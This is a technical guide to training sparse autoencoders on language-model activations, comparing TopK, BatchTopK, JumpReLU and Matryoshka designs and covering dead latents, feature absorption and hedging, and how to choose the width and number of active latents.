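*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the encoder's job in two. One set of scores decides which latents are active, and another decides how strongly:

$$f = H(z_{gate}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{mag})$$

Here $H$ is a step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Both sets of scores use the same weight matrix, apart from a scaling factor for each latent and separate biases, so the second set adds few parameters. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores, so it does not shrink the magnitudes.

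The step function blocks the gradient, however, so the reconstruction error can't teach the gate which latents to switch on. The full loss adds a second reconstruction, computed from the gate scores alone with a frozen copy of the decoder:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{gate})_i + \|x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{gate}))\|^2$$

Running the decoder twice adds about 50% to the compute for each training step. A Gated autoencoder with shared weights computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU autoencoder. There is little reason to start with Gated today, since JumpReLU doesn't need the second reconstruction.

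### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

With TopK, the loss for a selected latent in the one-feature example is just $(1 - a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1$. There is no shrinkage because the loss has no term that favours smaller activations. TopK also fixes L0 in advance, whereas with a penalty you have to guess $\lambda$ and train the autoencoder to find out the resulting L0.

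The drawback is that every token gets $k$ latents, whether its activation is simple or complicated. The autoencoder also adapts to the $k$ used in training. When Gao and colleagues increased $k$ after training, keeping slightly more latents improved the reconstruction a little, but keeping many more made it substantially worse. If an autoencoder was trained at $k = 64$, you can cut the code down to its 32 strongest latents, but you can't expect a good code with 200. Training on the loss at $k$ plus one-eighth of the loss at $4k$ largely fixes this, but makes the reconstruction at $k$ slightly less accurate.

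Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ highest scores. The average is still $k$ active latents per token, but in one of their autoencoders some tokens had only one and others had more than 80. The tokens with very few included the marker at the start of a text, whose activation carries little information.

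Pooling causes a problem once training is over. Suppose that a latent scores 0.8 on some token, and that the cut-off happens to fall at 0.7 in a batch of simple prose but at 0.9 in a batch of dense code. The latent would be active in one batch and silent in the other, although the activation is identical. Analysing one token at a time would avoid that, but it would also turn BatchTopK back into TopK. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold. They record the smallest positive value that survives in each of a number of batches, take the average as $\theta$, and from then on use

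$$f_i = z_i \text{ if } z_i > \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure. With a fixed threshold, L0 can drift away from $k$ on text unlike the training data, so it's best to measure L0 on your own text. All latents share this threshold, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out that no gradient moves it directly. The paper suggests that this is one reason BatchTopK performs worse than JumpReLU when L0 is high, because the shared threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

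### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, $\theta_i$, and learns it during training. Lieberum and colleagues chose it for Gemma Scope. The loss charges directly for the number of active latents:

$$f_i = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

For the feature of size 1, an active latent now adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its value, so the loss is $(1 - a)^2 + \lambda$, and the best value is again exactly 1. Keeping an isolated feature of size $s$ reduces the squared error by $s^2$, so it lowers the loss when $s^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the ideal code omits features smaller than 0.2 and keeps the others at full size.

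The thresholds are hard to learn by gradient descent. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and scores 0.8 on some token. Raising the threshold to 0.501 changes neither the latent's value nor the number of active latents, so the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero. The same holds for any token unless its score is exactly 0.5, where the loss jumps and the slope is undefined.

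The average loss over many tokens is smooth, however. Raising the threshold to 0.501 switches the latent off on the few tokens whose scores lie between 0.5 and 0.501, and the average changes slightly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

In this formula, $I_i$ is how much the squared error rises if a latent at its threshold is set to zero, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at that threshold. If these borderline activations reduce the error by more than $\lambda$, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, which keeps more of them. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises.

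Hardly any token in a batch sits exactly at the threshold, so the estimate has to use tokens nearby. A straight-through estimator does this by running the real step function forwards but substituting an invented slope for it when computing gradients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a box of width $\varepsilon$, the bandwidth, centred on the threshold. For a batch of $N$ tokens, this gives

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{|z_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} (I_i - \lambda)$$

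A bandwidth that is too small makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside the box, while one that is too large includes tokens far from the threshold. Triangular and bell-shaped windows gave similar results to the box, so the shape hardly matters. The penalty updates only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder are trained only on reconstruction.

The bandwidth must suit the scale of the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked across layers and models, but only after rescaling the activations to an average squared length of 1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains on artificial data, uses a bandwidth of 1.0. If activations with lengths in the hundreds were not rescaled, a bandwidth of 0.001 would leave almost no values inside the box, and the thresholds would barely change during training.

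The penalty strength $\lambda$ doesn't transfer well between models either. To get an L0 of about 16, Bussmann and colleagues needed $\lambda = 0.004$ on GPT-2 Small but 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B. One way to avoid searching for it is to penalise the distance from a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{target}} - 1\right)^2$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues got close to their targets this way with $\lambda = 1$. The method can miss its target if something disturbs the scores. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds random noise to the scores, and its two noisiest runs ended with an L0 of 122 and 203, against a target of 256. Ordinary training has no such noise, but the final L0 is still worth checking.

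TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders do, and these latents tend to be hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in the autoencoders that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, so they are mostly a nuisance when you read lists of active latents.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

In all of these designs the order of the latents means nothing. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and other researchers proposed in 2025, gives it a meaning by nesting several dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. It still needs one of the selection rules above, typically BatchTopK. If $M$ is a list of increasing sizes, the loss is

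$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \left\| x - \Big(b_{dec} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i d_i\Big) \right\|^2$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. With sizes of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, for example, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first 8,192, then all of them.

The earliest latents contribute to every term, so training favours broad, common features there and leaves the details for later ones. Bhalla and colleagues describe the result as a hierarchical dictionary. This design is meant to stop specific latents from firing in place of general ones, though its success also depends on width and L0. The full dictionary usually reconstructs a little less accurately than an ordinary one with the same L0, because its first latents can't specialise as freely. The extra reconstructions add little computation, since each one just adds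 the next group of latents to the previous reconstruction.

### One training step

A TopK autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and $k = 50$, makes a convenient example. With a batch size of 4,096, one step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 shuffled, rescaled activations, each with 4,096 numbers.
2. Encode them by subtracting $b_{dec}$ and multiplying by $W_{enc}$. This produces 65,536 scores per activation, or 268 million in total.
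3. Select the 50 highest scores for each activation and set the others to zero, which leaves 204,800 nonzero values.
4. Decode the 50 values into a reconstruction of each activation.
5. Compute the loss from the squared error, plus any penalty or auxiliary term.
6. Compute the gradients and update the weights with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
7. Rescale each decoder column to length 1.

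A JumpReLU autoencoder compares each score with its threshold in step 3 and adds the L0 penalty in step 5. BatchTopK selects the same number of values, 204,800, from the whole batch at once.

In step 6, part of each column's gradient points along the column and would only change its length, which the rescaling in step 7 undoes. That part would still distort Adam's record of recent gradients, so Gao and colleagues remove it before the update. Training with an L1 penalty requires either the rescaling or a version of the penalty that accounts for column length. TopK doesn't require the rescaling, though Gao and colleagues found that it slightly improved reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that it made no difference to the accuracy of JumpReLU autoencoders.

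Nearly all the necessary computation is in the encoder, which has to compute every score to find the highest ones. That takes about 540 million operations per activation here, while adding up 50 decoder directions takes about 0.4 million. Ordinary software loses this saving in the decoder because it multiplies the full decoder matrix by a code that is almost all zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip the zeros, which in theory cuts the total computation by up to a factor of six. These routines were important for their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, but they aren't needed for a width of 65,536.

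### Dead latents

Researchers call a latent dead if it stops activating or never starts. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. A latent that doesn't activate adds nothing to the reconstruction, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, and its gradient is zero. It can start activating only if other weights change enough. When Gao and colleagues took no steps to prevent this, up to 90% of latents died, so most of the encoder's computation was wasted.

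Two precautions brought this down. One is to start each encoder row pointing the same way as its decoder column, so that a latent initially responds to the direction it writes. The other is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents the leftovers to work on. After the normal reconstruction, it takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$, picks the dead latents with the highest scores (typically 512), and uses them alone to produce $\hat{e}$, a reconstruction of the error. The full loss is

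$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Dead latents now have a gradient that pulls them towards whatever the active ones are missing. AuxK adds about 10% to the cost of training, because it reuses the encoder scores. With both precautions, only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 autoencoder were dead.

Bricken and colleagues periodically resampled dead latents, giving them new weights aimed at activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gated autoencoders trained with their original loss also needed resampling, and around 40% of their latents were still dead at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents at that layer, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

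Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are dead before training begins. If $w_i$ is a latent's encoder row and $\mu$ is the mean activation, its score at the start, with the biases at zero, is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every token. In some models a few coordinates have a large, nearly constant value, which makes $\mu$ large. A latent that points away from $\mu$ then has a negative score on every input, and one that points towards it is active on everything. Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. For 100,000 activations, the predicted share of latents with permanently negative scores is

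$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to almost nothing at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at 5 and about 39% at 15. TopK can lose many more, because the latents that point most directly along $\mu$ have the highest scores on every token.

AuxK can't revive a latent whose score is always negative, because it also sets negative scores to zero. Such a latent can recover only after $b_{dec}$ has learned the mean. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. Starting $b_{dec}$ at the centre of the activations fixes this. On AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

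Dead latents are much less of a problem in language models. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, so centring is mainly a precaution there. They recommend centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a sample of activations. The median also helps in models with massive activations, because a few enormous vectors hardly move it but can shift the mean a long way. Even with centring, latents can still die later if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high.

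### Recipes, cost and a default

The recipes below come from projects of very different sizes. Warm-up means starting a setting low and raising it gradually.

| Recipe | Sparsity | Other settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues (Qwen3-Instruct SAE) | JumpReLU with a target L0; bandwidth 0.001 | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴; batches of 20,480; sparsity warm-up over 2,000 steps |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | JumpReLU with a range of $\lambda$; bandwidth 0.001 | Learning rate 7 × 10⁻⁵; batches of 4,096; sparsity warm-up over 10,000 steps; 8 billion activations |
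| *Qwen-Scope* | TopK with $k$ = 50 or 100 | Auxiliary loss with weight 1/32; unusually long activations removed |
| Gao and colleagues | TopK with a range of $k$ | Constant learning rate; mostly batches of 131,072; auxiliary loss with weight 1/32 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | BatchTopK with $k$ = 16, 32 or 64 | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁴; batches of 4,096; auxiliary loss; 1 billion activations |

The two JumpReLU recipes use different batch sizes and numbers of warm-up steps, but both warm up over 40.96 million activations (steps multiplied by batch size). Warm-up lets latents learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength, so it makes sense to measure it in activations and use fewer steps with larger batches.

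The sparsity level, $k$ or $\lambda$, matters most because it changes what the latents mean. The learning rate is the next most important setting. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which training still converged scaled with the inverse square root of the width, so an autoencoder four times as wide needs about half the rate. Rescaling the activations is also important, especially for JumpReLU. Other settings matter less. With suitable learning rates, different batch sizes gave nearly the same final loss, and moderate changes to $\alpha$ or to the number of dead latents in AuxK had little effect.

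He and colleagues used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs for their suite, but one GPU can train a single autoencoder on 500 million activations. For an autoencoder of width 65,536 on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, running the first 20 layers of the language model takes an estimated 9 billion operations per token, and a training step with ordinary matrix multiplication adds about 3 billion. An Nvidia A100 that sustains 150 trillion operations per second, around half its peak, would finish in about 11 hours. Running the language model takes nearly three-quarters of that time, so training a second autoencoder on the same activations adds only about three hours. The autoencoder's weights, gradients and Adam's running averages take up about 9 gigabytes of memory.

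For a first autoencoder, BatchTopK is a sensible default. You choose the average number of active latents, the number can still vary between tokens, and there is no bandwidth to set. The settings of Bussmann and colleagues are a good starting point at a width of about 16,000. A good setup starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, sets $b_{dec}$ to the geometric median, and uses AuxK with a weight of 1/32. If more than a few percent of latents are dead at the end of training, a lower learning rate is the first thing to try. The threshold needs to be estimated on fresh batches after training and saved with the weights, because anyone who loads the autoencoder without it will get a different code. JumpReLU becomes more attractive if you can do several runs or want a high L0, where separate thresholds seem to help.

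## Choosing the width and the number of active latents

An autoencoder's size depends on its width but not on its L0. For activations with 4,096 numbers and a width of 65,536, the encoder and decoder matrices together hold

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \approx 537 \text{ million}$$

weights, and the biases add only about 70,000 more. Doubling the width doubles this figure and nearly all of the computation in a training step. Raising L0 from 50 to 200 adds no weights and very little computation, because the encoder has to compute every score anyway.

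### The sparsity-reconstruction curve

If you train several autoencoders of the same width at different L0s and plot reconstruction error against L0, the curve falls, because extra active latents reduce the error. Wider autoencoders usually have a lower curve, since they have more specialised latents available. Researchers often compare designs this way and prefer the one with the lowest curve.

The steepness of the curve depends on how error is measured. He et al. found that, averaged over the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance, but it generally improved the model's performance when the reconstructions replaced its own activations. Massive activations could be part of the reason, since a few latents can then explain most of the variance and leave little room for improvement. Wider autoencoders weren't always better either. At the attention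 outputs, they recovered the model's performance less consistently than narrower ones with the same L0.

The curve has no lowest point at which to stop. You also can't set the width by counting the model's features, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, their number is unknown. A better way to choose is to look at what goes wrong when the width is too small and when it is too large.

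### Splitting and absorption

As the width grows, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Lowering L0 also increases splitting. Splitting does little harm if you can find all the narrower latents, and sometimes they are the ones you want.

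Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but stops activating on some of its cases. Suppose one feature, for words that start with S, has direction $g$, and another, for the word "short", has direction $s$, where $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The feature $s$ never appears without $g$, so the activation is either $g$ or $g + s$. An autoencoder with two latents can represent these activations in two ways.

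| | Separate latents | One merged latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder directions | $g$ and $s$ | $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Code for $g$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Code for $g + s$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| L1 of the code for $g + s$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 of the code for $g + s$ | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The merged version is just as accurate and has a lower L1 and L0, so a penalty on either favors it, however weak the penalty is. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this code exactly, with $g - s$ as the first row and $\sqrt{2}\,s$ as the second. The first latent then appears to detect words starting with S, but it does not activate on "short". TopK has no penalty, but when $k$ is small, merging allows another latent to be active and reduce the error. If $k$ is large enough for every feature present to have its own active latent, merging does not reduce the error.

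Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and demonstrated it on artificial data. Their autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly. When they changed the data so that one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the merged version for that pair and still recovered the other two correctly.

Chanin and colleagues then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder at layer 3 seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 is high only if a detector catches most of the true cases and raises few false alarms). It did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent pointed only slightly towards the direction that a linear probe had learned for S, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times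 as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. Once they had removed the S direction from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect, so the model had been using this direction.

"A is for Absorption" measured absorption across many autoencoders by looking for tokens where a probe identified the first letter correctly, no latent for that letter was active, and a single other latent carried the information. It found such cases in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with width and fell as L0 increased. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed feature. The test also covers only spelling, and only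 the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, because after those layers attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

Making the autoencoder narrower to avoid absorption causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

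Suppose there is only one latent, $g$ is present on 25% of tokens, and $s$ is present on a fifth of those. A latent pointing along $g$ misses $s$ on 5% of all tokens, so the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the latent to point along $g + 0.24s$ lowers the error to about 0.038, which is the lowest that one latent can reach with zero biases and the same direction in the encoder and decoder. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on features with these frequencies, it contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one, which matches the calculation. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because $s$ never appears without $g$, so the tilt doesn't make the latent active on more tokens.

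This can happen even if the two features don't form a hierarchy. If they tend to appear together, the latent picks up a positive amount of the second feature, although a strong L1 penalty can prevent it in this case. If one tends to be absent when the other is present, the latent picks up a negative amount.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and trained it further, along with a copy that had no added latents. If an old latent had been representing a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should move away from the new latent's. In a separate case study, they added one latent, which learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that moved furthest from the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

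At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was severe at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as the width increased but didn't reach zero even at 65,536. L0 had a much smaller effect. So narrow autoencoders have more hedging, while wide ones have more absorption.

### Too few or too many active latents

An L0 that is too low also makes latents mix features, even if the autoencoder has a latent for each one. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, demonstrates this with artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. Autoencoders trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, including negative amounts of features that rarely appeared alongside its own. In a language model, for example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of the feature for Harry Potter.

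Squared error encourages this because, with only five active latents, a latent that also includes parts of features that often occur with its own can reconstruct some of what the code leaves out. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers relying on the standard curve would therefore reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, *Sparse but Wrong* started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, and training still moved it away from that solution.

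An L0 that is too high also distorts latents, but many were still correct at an L0 of 18, so it is safer to start training with a high L0. When L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder recovered the features, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require it. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should resemble one another more. Their measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

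$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

where $m$ is the width and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. On the artificial data, this was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B the curve had a clear minimum, while for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B it was nearly flat over a wide range. In both models $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, which was also roughly where small classifiers built on the latents did best.

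The rule is therefore to train at several L0s, plot $c_{dec}$, and reject the L0s on the steep left side of the curve. It can't identify the best L0 precisely, and *Sparse but Wrong* recommends using it alongside other tests. The figure of 200 comes from two small models at one width, so it may not hold for other models or widths. Still, it is higher than any L0 listed earlier for public suites.

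With a high L0, there are more active latents to read for each token. Smith and colleagues also found that, in most designs, latents became harder to interpret on average as L0 rose, when they weighted frequently active latents more heavily. The best L0 for a classifier may therefore be too high for someone reading the active latents by hand.

### How far Matryoshka training helps

Absorption is much less common in a Matryoshka autoencoder, where smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activation. If the general latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short", any smaller dictionary that lacks the "short" latent reconstructs the activation less well.

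*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared Matryoshka autoencoders with ordinary BatchTopK ones at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

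As the width increased from 4,000 to 65,000, the Matryoshka autoencoders stayed the same or improved on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer, although the extra reconstructions need little arithmetic.

The inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder row while hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel. They weighted each nested dictionary's error, giving smaller dictionaries smaller weights. With five levels, setting each weight to 0.75 times that of the next larger dictionary gave better results on several tests than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka autoencoder. However, higher weights did better on one test of removing a misleading cue, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't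 explain why. One set of weights also can't balance every pair of features, because some pairs need more correction than others.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear in another training run or at another L0.

### Whether wider autoencoders settle on a fixed set of features

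Bricken and colleagues suggested that a large enough autoencoder might find the "true features" of a model. If so, a wider autoencoder would come closer to those features, and the main argument against it would be the extra compute it needs. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that this suggestion is unlikely to be right. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be broken down further.

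"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Some of these latents reduced the smaller autoencoder's error, so they carried information that it lacked, and the smaller autoencoders were therefore incomplete. Others repeated information that was already there, and they increased the error unless they replaced similar latents. Some latents in the larger autoencoder also resembled several in the smaller one, as if combining them.

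To look for latents that combine simpler concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Sparsity encourages such combinations because they let the autoencoder activate fewer latents. For example, six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for each coloured shape, but an autoencoder with nine can give every pair its own latent and activate just one. The researchers conclude that training wider autoencoders probably won't produce a canonical set of latents, and recommend trying several widths for each task.

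Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that a model builds each activation from at most $K$ of a fixed set of $M$ features, called atoms, and that the activation contains enough information to recover them. They prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of atoms, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

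Real autoencoders are too small to hold every atom and only approximate the activations. For these, the theory predicts that a larger dictionary recovers more of the commonest atoms, provided that it is close to the best possible and its sparsity is suitable. If $p_i$ is how often atom $i$ is present and the atoms are in order from commonest to rarest, a dictionary of width $m$ is sure to recover atom $i$ when

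$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit. This guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the width only doubles the number of atoms it covers, although far more were recovered in simulations.

The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with TopK autoencoders at widths from 512 to 131,072.

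| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Many latents in a small autoencoder have a match in every larger one | About 70% of decoder directions at width 4,096 had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, at all five larger widths |
| Autoencoders trained on different data share many latents | 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis |
| Large enough autoencoders recover both general features and their special cases | For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery was best at width 65,536 or 131,072 |

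The third prediction implies that a general latent lost to splitting should return if the autoencoder becomes wide enough. Recovery of the feature for words starting with "a" did fall and then rise as the width grew. But the widest autoencoders also had 128 active latents per input, while the narrowest had 32. When the researchers gave the narrow ones 128, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too few active latents, which fits the evidence from *Sparse but Wrong*.

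These tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. Activations for individual tokens inside a language model may behave differently. Matching latents also don't prove that the model is built from atoms, since regularities in the text could lead different autoencoders to similar directions. The results are evidence against the view that wider autoencoders simply replace broad latents with narrow ones, but they don't rule out the combinations that Leask and colleagues found. Both sets of findings are reasons to test more than one width, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest testing a higher $k$ whenever you increase the width.

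### Latents that are active on many tokens

L0 is an average, so it doesn't show how evenly activations are spread across latents. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 (0.5) as 50 latents each active on 1% of tokens. TopK and the L0 penalty therefore don't discourage the hard-to-interpret latents, mentioned earlier, that are active on more than 10% of tokens.

Smith and colleagues tried to remove these latents from JumpReLU autoencoders by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the penalty has the form

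$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that is active on 1% of tokens costs 10% more than under the ordinary penalty, while one that is active on half of them costs six times as much.

In autoencoders with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the changed penalty almost eliminated the very frequent latents and changed little else in the frequency distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared well with TopK. Latents also tended to be easier to interpret when the researchers weighted them by frequency. However, the researchers hadn't tested the change on practical tasks, and they warned that it might just split one unreadable latent into several unreadable ones that are each active less often.

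A reader of the post objected that frequent latents might be directions in a part of the activation that the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them up would make the autoencoder less faithful to the model, even if interpretability scores improved. The researchers said this was plausible.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) provides evidence for the objection. Sun and Stolfo found that frequent latents tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as you would expect if each pair represents a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one for each sign. They also removed the directions these latents covered from the activations and trained new autoencoders, which suppressed new frequent latents. If frequent latents were only a side effect of training, they should have formed again. Sun and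 Stolfo linked some of them to a token's position in the text, its part of speech, or the model's uncertainty about the next token.

It is better to inspect frequent latents before suppressing them. Leaving them out of a list of active latents can make the list easier to read, but removing them from the reconstruction could discard information that the model uses.

### Continuous quantities

Some properties vary smoothly and don't fit the assumption that each feature has one direction. Bhalla and colleagues found that activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours lie on curved shapes, which they call concept manifolds. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly.

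Suppose a language model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. An autoencoder could cover the circle's plane with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, and use at most two of them for any day. Or it could give each day its own latent and use only one at a time. The second solution, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling, is sparser, and a wide autoencoder has enough latents for it. For a quantity such as temperature, the autoencoder could keep dividing the range into smaller pieces as its width grows, with no natural stopping point. Many divisions would be equally good, which could explain some of the differences between training runs.

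They tested this on artificial data made from known shapes, using autoencoders with 512 latents. A small group of latents represented each shape best when about four latents were active. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active. When more were active, many were redundant at each point and each became less specific, which they call dilution. In practice, they often found a mixture of these solutions, so one latent may show only a fragment of a continuous concept.

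The fragments can sometimes be put back together after training. The researchers recorded which latents were active on each input and fitted an Ising model, a physics model that here estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to activate together or exclude each other. Strongly linked latents formed groups that matched the original shapes. For a continuous concept, searching for such groups is therefore more useful than repeatedly changing the width to try to find a single latent.

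### A tuning procedure

The table gives reasonable starting points. The best setting depends on the use, and most of the evidence comes from models with one or two billion parameters.

| Intended use | Width | L0 | Design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting or steering a broad concept | 16,000 to 65,000 | Around 200 | Matryoshka |
| Finding rare or unexpected patterns | 65,000 or more, compared with a narrower one | Around 200, higher if general latents have gaps | Matryoshka |
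| Reading the code for single tokens | 16,000 to 65,000 | The lowest value that $c_{dec}$ doesn't rule out | BatchTopK or Matryoshka |
| Putting reconstructions back into the model | As wide as you can afford | 200 or more | BatchTopK or JumpReLU |

From there, you can tune the settings as follows.

1. Choose one width from the table and train at L0s of about 400, 200, 100 and 50 on the same activations. On the A100 setup described earlier, this takes roughly 20 hours in total.
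2. Plot $c_{dec}$ and discard any L0 at which it has risen sharply. If it is still falling at 400, add a higher value.
3. Compare the remaining autoencoders on the intended task. For detection, collect varied examples of a general concept and check whether its main latent is silent on particular kinds of example. For reconstruction, measure how much the model's loss rises.
4. If the main latent has gaps, raise L0 or switch to Matryoshka training before changing the width. If it responds to related concepts as well, try a wider autoencoder.
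5. Repeat the L0 comparison whenever you change the width, because the best value at 16,000 may be too low at 131,000.

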